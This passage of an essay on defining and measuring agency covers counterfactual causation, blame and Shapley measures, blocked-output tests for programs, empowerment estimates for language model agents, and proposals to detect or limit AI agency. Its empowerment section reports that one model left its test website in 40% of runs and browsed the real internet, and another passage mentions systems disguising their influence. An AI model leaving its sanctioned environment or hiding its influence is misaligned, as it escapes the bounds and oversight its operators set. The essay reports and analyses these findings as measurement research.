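Filan later found the opposite problem, an optimiser that makes no difference or even a negative one. He based the example on Frankfurt's (1969) *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, which argues against the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants a man called Jones to do something, but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will force him to do it by a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part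 in what Jones did.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go, thinking hard and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if Filan plays very badly or vanishes. Suppose Filan wins 55% of such games and Shin would win 95%. Filan's presence then lowers his side's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, so a definition that compares outcomes with and without him implies that he is optimising to lose.

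Philosophers dispute whether Frankfurt's own case is possible. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the "flicker" objection that Jones still has a small alternative, because he could have given the sign that would make Black intervene. Defenders of the case usually reply that Jones doesn't decide to give an involuntary sign, so his responsibility can't depend on it. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects that the cases are incoherent, because nothing could cause someone to perform an *action* that he cannot avoid performing.

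Neither objection undermines the Go example. Black would have to make Jones himself act, while Shin only has to play in Filan's place. Filan could have stopped playing at any time, but he could not have changed the result, and that is enough to cause trouble for a measure based on results.

A reader of the Go example gave a better reply. If Filan only wanted his side to win, then playing instead of letting Shin play was a mistake. But he probably wanted to win *by himself*, which he does in 55% of games if he plays and in none if he vanishes, so the difference is positive again.

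The reader would allow only goals with a simple description, since otherwise we could fit a goal to any behaviour. Even so, the reply fails for agents who are mistaken, including a player who does care only about his side winning but doesn't know that Shin is there. The reader's example is Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a button. People have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. If we judge her behaviour by its effects, she seems to hate paintings.

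To judge Alice correctly, we have to consider all the situations in which she might have seen the same evidence, and in most of those the button does create paintings. That requires deciding how probable each situation is. If we use our own probabilities, agents who start from different ones will look foolish, and if we use Alice's, we first have to find out what they are. The reply works for the Go player, but to apply the measure we now need to know what the agent wants and believes, whereas before we needed to know only what happens.

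### Two pilots on one boat

The same problem arises for the pilot whose backup will steer left if she doesn't. The boat enters the left channel on 80% of trips whatever she does, so her difference from inaction and her empowerment are both 0. Her optimisation power for entering the left channel falls from 3.32 bits to 0.32, because the boat would probably go left even if she did nothing.

If the backup steps in with probability r, the pilot's difference is 0.7 × (1 − r). With a backup who is 90% reliable, it is 0.07. Yet she steers the same way on every trip, whether the backup is alert, asleep or not on board.

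Lewis dealt with preemption by looking at the steps between an action and its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second sees this and holds back. Once the bullet is in the air, the second has given up his chance, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. A chain of dependence therefore runs from the first assassin to the death, but none runs from the second. Lewis counts the start of any such chain as a cause.

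Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use causal models instead. In the version that *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* uses, an event is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

- *Both happened.*
- *The outcome depends on the event once we hold some other facts fixed.* There must be a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we keep them at their actual values and change the event, the outcome disappears.
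- *Nothing in the cause is superfluous.* If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing is not a further cause.

To apply this to the two pilots, suppose the rudder never fails and a boat that nobody steers never goes left. Each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Backup = 1 − Pilot

Left = max(Pilot, Backup)

The pilot steered, so Pilot = 1, Backup = 0 and Left = 1. If we only set Pilot to 0, Backup becomes 1 and the boat still goes left. But the backup did not in fact steer, so under the definition we can hold Backup at 0. Setting Pilot to 0 then gives Left = 0, which makes the pilot's steering a cause. The backup's sitting still is not a cause, because the boat would still have gone left if she had steered too.

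We can repair the difference from inaction in the same way, by holding the backup's hands off the wheel. With the original percentages, steering then gives an 80% chance of the left channel and not steering gives 10%. The pilot's difference is 0.7 again, as it would be if she were alone. This fits Frankfurt's argument that an unused backup should not affect what we say about the person who acted.

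The repair works less well if both pilots steer left at once and either would have been enough. Holding the backup's steering fixed now keeps the boat going left whatever the pilot does, so neither pilot is a cause on her own. The boat fails to go left only if we change both actions, so the cause is the two actions together, and each is *part of a cause*. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) compares three versions of the definition and accepts that, under the one used here, what we ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes. It also concedes that nobody can prove a definition of causation right, only that it is useful.

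Holding facts fixed can also create causes where there are none. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy by which counterfactual accounts handle preemption gives the wrong answer for *switches*, which change the route to an outcome but not the outcome itself. The river has a switch if all its channels empty into one lake. Suppose steering left sends the boat down the left channel and not steering sends it down the middle one:

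Middle = 1 − Left

Lake = max(Left, Middle)

The boat went left, so Middle = 0. If we hold Middle at 0 and suppose the pilot didn't steer, the boat is in neither channel and never reaches the lake. Steering left therefore counts as a cause of reaching the lake, although the boat would have got there without any steering.

These are the same equations as for the two pilots, with different labels, so we can't use them to explain why it is reasonable to hold the backup still but not to hold the boat out of the middle channel. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that there must be more to causation than the equations, and adds a theory of defaults, or what normally happens. It is normal for a pilot to sit idle but not for a boat to pass the fork without entering any channel, so we could permit only the comparison with the idle pilot. Causation then depends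 on a judgement about what is normal, as the choice of baseline already did.

### Blame, praise and intention

Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who wrote *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat causation as only one ingredient of responsibility. Another is the *degree of blameworthiness*, which starts from how much more likely the action *a* made a bad outcome φ than an alternative *a′* would have:

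δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

They then reduce this to allow for how much more the alternative would have cost:

blame(a, a′, φ) = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the cost of an action. N must be larger than any action's cost, and the larger it is, the less costs count. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of this expression over *all* the alternatives, so doing nothing has no special status. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost factor can bring the blame close to 0.

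This deals with the gardener case. In the river case, suppose the middle channel has rocks and the pilot leaves the rudder alone. Her difference from inaction is 0, but the boat has an 80% chance of hitting the rocks, compared with 10% if she had steered to either side. So δ is 0.7. If steering would have cost her 4 units more than sitting still and N is 10, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

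Comparing an action with every alternative would give absurd results for credit. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, the formula makes Bob fully responsible for Tom's survival, because Bob could have shot him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure *praise* against a default action, typically doing nothing, and give no praise for outcomes the agent did not intend.

Their reference set of alternatives for *intention* need not contain inaction. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If everyone expected him to take the other job and the set contains only that one, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

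Blameworthiness depends on probabilities held before the action, and these need not be the agent's own. A drunk driver may have thought he was safe, so we would use the beliefs he should have had. The choice of probabilities also matters when a backup could have produced the same outcome. In one version of Frankfurt's story, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. The poisoning is a cause of Smith's death, but if Black is certain to succeed under the chosen probabilities, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. It rises as Black's probability of success falls.

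Frankfurt would reject that zero, since he thinks Black makes no difference to Jones's responsibility. But if Jones doesn't know about Black and we calculate blame from Jones's own reasonable beliefs, poisoning Smith makes Smith's death far more likely, so the blame is high. The two views conflict only when Jones knew that Smith would die whatever Jones did. Even then, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count him as a cause of the death and as having intended it. The zero plausibly reflects whether he could have expected to save Smith by acting differently, but it is a poor measure of how much he did.

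### Results that were not already settled

Another comparison comes from the logic of agency, which has operators that formalise "the agent sees to it that". On the *deliberative* version, a pilot sees to it that the boat goes left if her choice guarantees that it does and the result was not already settled, meaning that at least one future open at that moment has the boat going somewhere else.

Under von Wright's stricter comparison with passivity, the pilot gets no credit when a backup is ready. Under the deliberative operator, the pilot does see to it that the boat goes left if the backup is free to sit still, because there is then a future in which neither steers. The operator also treats inaction like any other choice. If drifting were certain to take the boat down the middle, a pilot who left the rudder alone when she could have steered would see to it that the boat went there.

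But the operator gives only a yes or no answer and requires certainty, as von Wright's scheme does, so a pilot whose rudder sometimes fails never sees to it that her boat goes left. With a perfect rudder, she gets full credit if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that her backup would do nothing, and no credit if the backup is a machine that cannot fail. The difference from inaction would be almost the same in both cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also complain that this kind of logic lacks counterfactuals, and they expect it to handle standard examples from the study of causation poorly.

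### Dividing a result among several agents

If both pilots steer left and either one's steering is enough to turn the boat, then by the operator's definition each of them sees to it that the boat goes left. The but-for test gives each of them 0. Neither method provides a way to divide the result between them.

The problem grows with the number of agents. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine a hundred fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. Each fisherman is right that his own restraint would almost certainly have changed nothing, so his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0, even though the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

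Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the blame of groups first. They compare the probability of the bad outcome with what it would have been if the group had coordinated, and reduce the blame more the harder it would have been to coordinate. The group's blame is close to 0 if no two fishermen speak the same language, and high if they could easily have agreed on a limit. A larger group is never less to blame than a smaller group within it, because its members could have done whatever the smaller group could.

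They then divide the blame using the *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory. We imagine the agents joining one at a time and record how much each adds to what those before her could achieve. An agent's Shapley value is her average contribution over all possible orders.

In the two-pilot case, a group has a value of 1 if it can get the boat into the left channel and 0 if it can't. The first pilot to join adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each pilot comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. With the original percentages, the two pilots together raise the chance of the left channel by 0.7, so each has a Shapley value of 0.35.

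Hana Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people who would have to act differently for this agent's choice to be decisive. The table compares the three measures, assuming no chance and no costs.

| Case | But-for difference of each | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two pilots steer, either is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
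| Two pilots steer, both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Six voters win a vote 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Eleven voters win a vote 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| A hundred fishermen overfish, ten are enough | 0 | 1/91 | 1/100 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 1 in every row. They are also the only way of dividing the result that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, agents who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, an agent who never contributes anything gets nothing, and if we add two results together, each agent's shares add up too.

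The Shapley value gives each pilot 1/2 whether their help was essential or superfluous, because the shares must add up to the total. A measure of how much control each pilot has should probably distinguish these cases, since a pilot acting alone could keep the boat out of the left channel only when both pilots are needed to steer it there.

We also have to assume a value for every possible group, including groups that never formed. A hundred fishermen make about 10³⁰ groups, although symmetry means we don't have to check each one here. The value of the empty group is another baseline. If values depend only on what a group *could* do, a backup who never touched the wheel gets the same 0.5 as the pilot who steered.

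The biggest assumption is which things count as agents. Suppose we add the rudder to the two pilots. The boat goes left only if the group contains the rudder and at least one pilot. The rudder completes such a group in four of the six orders in which the three can join, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and each pilot gets 1/6. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the rudder as four times as important as either pilot.

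### What a better comparison can repair

The comparison fails for the gardener, the pilot with a backup and the pair who both steer. We can get a sensible answer in each case by comparing neglect with watering, assuming the backup does nothing, or averaging over groups. But the answer depends on the question. The pilot with a backup makes a difference of 0 if her employer is deciding whether he needs her, and 0.7 if he wants to know what her steering did on the trip. He can't work out which question to ask from the probabilities alone.

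No choice of baseline solves the problem with the liver. It greatly increases its owner's bank balance whether we compare it with a missing liver, an idle one or one that behaves at random. Likewise, a measure based on effects alone must give the rope holding the boat's wheel to the left the same score as a pilot who steers left, whatever baseline we choose and whichever facts we hold fixed.

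## Detecting agentic behaviour in software

Before we can measure a running program's agency, we have to find the agent. Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to do this in *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015). He thought agents in general are extremely hard to identify, because they need not have recognisable sensors, limbs and goals. But he thought a very powerful agent should be easier to find, because so much of the future depends on it.

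Armstrong imagines a snapshot of the world and defines the agent as the part that would be the most valuable to know about or to change. To make this more exact, he adds an observer that wants only to gather resources. The observer sees the whole snapshot but can pass on only a little of it to a copy of itself, which then acts. Almost any other agent would compete for the same resources, so the observer would almost certainly mention a powerful one. Alternatively, we could let the observer change a few details of the snapshot and see which ones it picks.

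We could also track this importance over time. If it suddenly drops in one location and rises in another, the agent at the first location may have created a second agent at the other. We could test whether the first agent still controls the second by asking whether changing the first agent's goals would still be valuable.

One commenter replied that this defines powerful *things*. On the river, the observer would surely mention a dam about to burst before any pilot. Armstrong had already conceded that his definition can pick out something that is not an agent, but he argued that such a thing would also have to be very important. That answer is good enough for finding dangers, but not for detecting agents. The definition also misses agents with modest aims. Armstrong expects that a good *satisficer*, an agent content with achieving enough, would never show up as powerful. A system might also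 try to disguise its influence.

### Blocking a program's outputs

Nobody can take a snapshot of the whole world, but we can take one of a computer. This makes it possible to compare a program's actions with inaction directly. The following procedure is an illustration and not an established test:

1. *Draw the boundary.* List every way in which the program can affect anything else, such as the files it changes, the messages it sends and the commands it runs.
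2. *Choose an outcome and a horizon.* For example, check whether a certain folder still contains its files after 24 hours. Anyone who chooses the outcome after seeing the results will nearly always find something that the program changed.
3. *Copy the environment.* Save the complete state of the computer and everything connected to it, so that every run starts from the same point.
4. *Run the copies in two groups.* In one group, deliver the program's outputs as usual. In the other, let the program run but discard its outputs before they reach anything.
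5. *Compare the outcomes.* The total variation distance between the two groups estimates the program's difference from inaction.

The smaller the effect, the more runs we need. Suppose the outcome occurs in 10% of blocked runs and 12% of delivered ones. We need about 3,800 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 10% against 11%, the difference made by the pilot with the tiny rudder, we need almost 15,000. For 10% against 80%, as with the full-sized rudder, fewer than ten are enough. The test therefore needs few runs for programs with large effects, which are usually the ones that matter most.

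Blocking a program's outputs can itself have drastic effects. If other programs are waiting for its replies, getting none may set off an alarm or shut down a server, so we might have to send a harmless default reply instead.

Like the bottle cap, a program can score high without being an agent. Suppose a scheduled script deletes the same 1,000 files every night. The files are always gone when we let its outputs through and always there when we block them, so its difference from inaction is 1.

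We can use the same copies for two more tests. To test for *choice*, we vary the program's instructions and surroundings and count how many different results it brings about. To test for *responsiveness*, we change what its actions do. For example, we could set up some copies so that deleting files frees no disk space. If a program deletes files to free space and can detect the change, it should stop or try something else.

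| Program | Difference from inaction | Results it brings about | Changes if deleting frees no space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script that always deletes the files | 1 | One | No |
| Program that deletes or restores the files on a coin toss | 0.5 | Two | No |
| Disk cleaner that looks for the best way to make room | 1 | Many | Yes |

If the disk cleaner also deletes these files under normal conditions, it gets the same score as the script for the difference it makes, so only the other two tests distinguish them.

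A program that deliberately does nothing needs a different test. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines a personal assistant that notices a warning from work, some messages about a school event and a reminder that its user has not moved for hours. It has to decide what is worth an interruption, and silence may be the best choice. In this theory, which Dias Ferreira has not tested by experiment, holding back counts as behaviour, and we infer agency from patterns of behaviour over time. An assistant that rightly stays silent all afternoon scores 0 when we block its outputs, and so does one that has crashed. To tell them apart, we could change one of the messages to report an injured child, which should make the working assistant alert its user.

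### The nearest existing experiments

Researchers already run experiments of this kind, although usually to find out why an AI agent failed. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an agent performs a task in a simulated environment with no randomness. The experimenters replay its recorded actions up to a chosen step and check that every observation matches the original exactly. They then replace the next action with another and let the same agent continue on its own. A checker decides whether the task succeeded.

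The agent still behaves partly at random, so it might do better on a second attempt even if nothing changed. The experimenters therefore add placebo runs, in which they replay the original action at the same step and let the agent continue. If the original run failed, but 30% of the placebo runs and 40% of the runs with the new action succeed, the new action gets credit for only 10 percentage points. A blocked-output test needs the same precaution, because comparing many blocked runs with a single recorded run would mix the program's effect with luck.

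If the replacement action were to do nothing, this procedure would measure the effect of one action against stepwise inaction, but not the effect of the agent as a whole, because the agent carries on acting afterwards. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) also uses randomised experiments, on three established sets of AI agent tasks. The interventions include reviewing an agent's use of a tool and giving it hostile feedback after it submits failing code. These experiments measure how the interventions affect the agent, whereas measuring agency requires measuring how the agent affects its environment.

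We often can't copy the surroundings, because they include people. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) instead studies software that raises alerts about people at high risk by treating records from before anyone used such software as a trial in which every decision was "no alert". The records show what happens without alerts, but not what an alert would have changed. The method therefore assumes that correct alerts do no harm and incorrect ones do no good, and calculates an upper and a lower limit for the outcome. Records of inaction are less informative about software that acts more often. The limits were 0.140 apart for software that raised few alerts and 0.454 apart for software that raised many more.

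Some programs affect the world only through what people do with their advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets two conditions for a measure of such a program's power. The measure must be zero if the program's messages have no causal effect, however clever they are. If the person always follows the advice, the measure must equal the power of a system that acts directly. A blocked-output test automatically meets the first condition, and it would meet the second if we measured power by the same outcomes in both cases. Only an experiment with real users could show how far a given program is from either extreme.

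### Estimating influence from behaviour

Estimating a program's influence from records of its behaviour is often easier than running it again with its outputs blocked. In an early example from robotics, *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) wanted simulated robots to learn faster by concentrating on the moments when they could move an object. They considered comparing each action with what would normally have happened, but noted that not every agent has a "no influence" action. They instead measured the mutual information between the robot's action and the object's next position, assuming that the robot chose its actions at random.

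This measure should be zero when the object is out of reach. In a task that involved picking up an object, Seitzer and colleagues checked it against a rule of thumb about how far the arm could move in one step. By that rule, the measure ranked a moment with influence above one without about 97% of the time, compared with 79% for a method based on contact between the arm and the object. But the measure can't identify which individual actions had an effect, because it reflects what the robot could affect at that moment rather than what it did. If the arm is close to an object and moves away from it, the measure still detects influence, because a different action would have moved the object.

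*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, a paper mainly from the company Semarx Research, applies its conditions to language models as well as robots. Besides choice and effect, which came up earlier, it requires *predictive asymmetry*:

ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, S is the current state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. The first term is how uncertain the next state is once we know the current state and the action. The second is how uncertain the current state and the action are once we know the next state. An agent must have a nonzero ΔH. Across 600 simulations of the double pendulum, which takes no actions, ΔH was almost exactly zero. For a simulated running robot, it averaged −0.56.

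This looks like a new test, but most of it is the choice condition in another form. The uncertainty that the two terms share cancels out, which leaves

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A).

In a steady state, the next state is as uncertain as the current one, so H(S′) equals H(S). The formula then reduces to −H(A | S), the negative of the uncertainty about the action once we know the state. The choice condition already requires this uncertainty to be greater than zero. If the robot was running steadily, its value of −0.56 means only that knowing its state left about 0.56 bits of uncertainty about its action.

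The experimenters had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, talk to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for a total of 4,574 turns, and concluded that language models have agency. The models meet the choice condition because they pick each word partly at random, and the effect condition because each reply influences the rest of the conversation. By this reasoning, turning off the randomness could remove a model's agency even if its answers hardly changed. The program that deletes or restores files on a coin toss, by contrast, meets all three conditions. Randomness is a poor substitute for choice, because the disk cleaner can choose well without it.

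The quantities in this theory may be more useful for noticing that something has gone wrong. In 168 trials, the experimenters disturbed the running robot or its surroundings, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its observations. An alarm based on these quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for one based on the robot's reward. But the first alarm had an advantage, because it went off if any one of four quantities changed enough.

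### Empowerment in language models

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated the influence of language models that browse websites and use software tools. Ordinary empowerment is calculated using the mix of actions that transmits the most information. They instead used the agent's actual mix of actions and called the result *effective empowerment*. The pilot who steers left on nine trips in ten and otherwise leaves the rudder alone has an effective empowerment of about 0.18 bits, compared with an ordinary empowerment of 0.66. The baseline is therefore the agent's usual behaviour, not inaction.

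Wilson and colleagues distinguish the control an environment allows in principle, the control an agent believes it has, and the control it can actually exercise. Effective empowerment seems closest to the third, because it doesn't count options the agent never discovers. But it also doesn't count options the agent knows about and has good reason not to use.

Influence is hard to estimate by counting when states are described in text, because one state can be described in many ways, such as "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". Song and colleagues converted each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then trained neural networks to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one, with and without information about the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future. The method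 doesn't use the agent's goal or reward.

In two small games where the correct values could be calculated directly, the estimates ranked situations in much the same order as those values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Effective empowerment fell when the models could not reason step by step before acting. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, it dropped from 0.29 to 0.09 bits.

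The results were more mixed on realistic tasks. Song and colleagues tested four models on four kinds of simulated website. On three of the four, models with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. But the correlation across all the websites pooled together was only 0.39. One model, Qwen, had high empowerment on an imitation of the forum Reddit although it did badly at the tasks. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test site and was browsing the real internet, so it was exercising control over things unrelated to the test.

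In simulated customer service for an airline, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. In customer service for a shop, it fell with model size. All three models failed nearly every shop task, and the smaller ones kept inventing invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. The method counted these mistakes as influence because each different error message is a distinguishable result. The board of useless switches poses the same problem, but here the models' own mistakes produced the variety of results.

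The measure was more successful at picking out important moments. Song and colleagues changed one website so that the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could manage the shop. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, although logging in earned no reward. The true value can't be negative, so the estimates can be wrong by about a tenth of a bit. For usernames alone, the difference between valid and invalid entries was not statistically significant. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but mistakes that produce varied errors could distort the scores of any model.

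### Finding agents that nobody has pointed out

All these experiments start with a known agent. To find an unknown one, we could look for a boundary. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know their values, also knowing the inside doesn't help us predict the outside. An algorithm can group together variables that help to predict one another, check whether each group has such a boundary, and then sort the variables on the boundary into inputs and outputs.

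Programmers have tried this in small simulated worlds, but there are problems even in principle. Real boundaries leak, so someone has to decide how much leakage to allow. Two agents that share a resource will affect each other, so the algorithm may count them as one. It may also count two identical autopilots as one if they respond to the same wind in the same way. It will misplace any variable that hardly changes during observation, such as an emergency switch. Having a boundary is also not enough for agency, as with Wentworth's rock.

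Companies face a more practical version of the problem when employees install AI agents without permission. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, count software as an agent if it uses a language model, repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and has tools to carry them out. They argue that every such agent has a *behavioural twin*, the same program connected to a service that does not use AI. A detector that uses only the pattern of processes and connections can't distinguish the two.

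Canale and Soulis tested this on one computer with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, repeating each test five times. Two detection rules that relied only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detector, which also considers which service a program is connected to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. They say the test is too small to rank detectors, but it shows why behaviour alone was not enough for their purpose.

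Whether flagging a twin is a mistake depends on what we are looking for. If the twin deletes the same files as the agent, it makes the same difference compared with inaction, and an owner worried about the files should want to know about both. For a company whose rules concern language models, the twin is a false alarm. Identifying the service is enough for the company, but it doesn't show whether the program has much agency in any of the senses discussed so far.

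### Measuring agency in order to limit it

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure and limit agency separately from intelligence. They argue that most tests of AI agents mix the two, because completing a task requires both. They propose three dimensions:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from one task to the next.
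- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance.
- *Goal persistence* is how long it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

Boddy and Joseph would measure these dimensions inside the model. As a language model runs, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates some property from these numbers, and researchers have used probes to find a model's assumptions about its user's age or education. They can also change the property by adding a fixed pattern to the numbers. Boddy and Joseph imagine an "agency slider" for each dimension, which a company or regulator could set from −1 to 1. A system that runs critical infrastructure might have low settings for preference rigidity and independent operation but a high one for goal persistence.

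The proposal lists four uses for such measurements: compulsory tests before release, limits that depend on a system's field, insurance premiums that rise with its agency, and an absolute ceiling to prevent disasters. It includes no experiments, so it is still unknown whether probes can find these three properties or whether the sliders would change them without side effects.

The proposal does not compare a system's actions with inaction, so limiting agency in this sense would not limit effects. The script that deletes 1,000 files has no internal preferences to probe, and a system with every slider at its lowest setting could still do great damage if someone gave it a harmful instruction. A regulator who cares about damage would need to measure effects as well. Unlike a blocked-output test, the probes might give warning of how a system would behave in untested situations.

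AI developers define agents in other ways. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasises that a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent sort existing tests into five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. One kind of test compares an agent's commands with a list of correct ones. Doing nothing is correct if the situation requires no command, so inaction is a possible answer rather than the baseline. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on whether a system pursues goals without detailed instructions, acts without human mediation and adapts to the unexpected.

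As of October 2026, no developer or public institute seems to have published a report that measures agency by comparison with inaction. Some may still be measuring a difference from inaction under another name. In many tests, the task would never be completed without the agent, so an agent that succeeds on 60% of its attempts has a difference from inaction of 0.6 for that outcome. The success rate no longer equals this difference when the task might have been completed anyway, which is more likely outside a test, where other people and programs are also at work.

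### Agency as something people attribute

Some social scientists reject attempts to measure agency. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, rather than a property of an individual system, and that these judgements vary with the observer and the situation. The paper quotes the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems are gaining agency, and we can only study when people start to treat them as agents.

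Grammar gives anthropologists some evidence of whom speakers treat as an agent and in which situations. Some languages, including Samoan, can mark a boy who throws a rock differently from a boy who falls. In one study that Timaite and Castelle cite, some participants experienced a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

Timaite and Castelle also discuss the sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom an actor is whatever makes a difference. His examples include a hammer, a cat and a door closer, which works much like the spring on von Wright's door. Latour's view resembles measuring agency by the difference from inaction, but Timaite and Castelle think it neglects power and accountability. If a company persuades the public that its model is an agent, people may blame the model for harm that the company caused. Timaite and Castelle therefore want to know how people come to treat an AI system as an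 agent that can be held to account. Some sociologists call this process *social licensing*, and Timaite and Castelle think regulators should have a role in it.

A defender of measurement can accept much of this. People who disagree about whether a program is an agent can still run it on copies of a computer and agree on how often the files disappear. The result does not settle whom to blame. If we blocked the administrator's command to schedule the script, the files would survive too, so her command also makes a difference of 1. Similarly, a court that uses the but-for test may find that several people's conduct was necessary for an injury and must still decide who is liable.

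The objection applies more strongly to the choices made before the measurement. Someone decides where to draw the program's boundary, what counts as doing nothing and which outcomes matter. A company could draw the boundary around its model and report a large effect without measuring the effect of its own decision to release it. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore state all these choices, not just the baseline.

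A measured effect can also give people a reason to change their minds. Suppose customers believe a chatbot decides who gets a refund, but blocking its messages to the refund office changes nothing because a clerk decides every case without reading them. The customers may still treat the chatbot as the one in charge, but anyone who wants a decision reversed should talk to the clerk.
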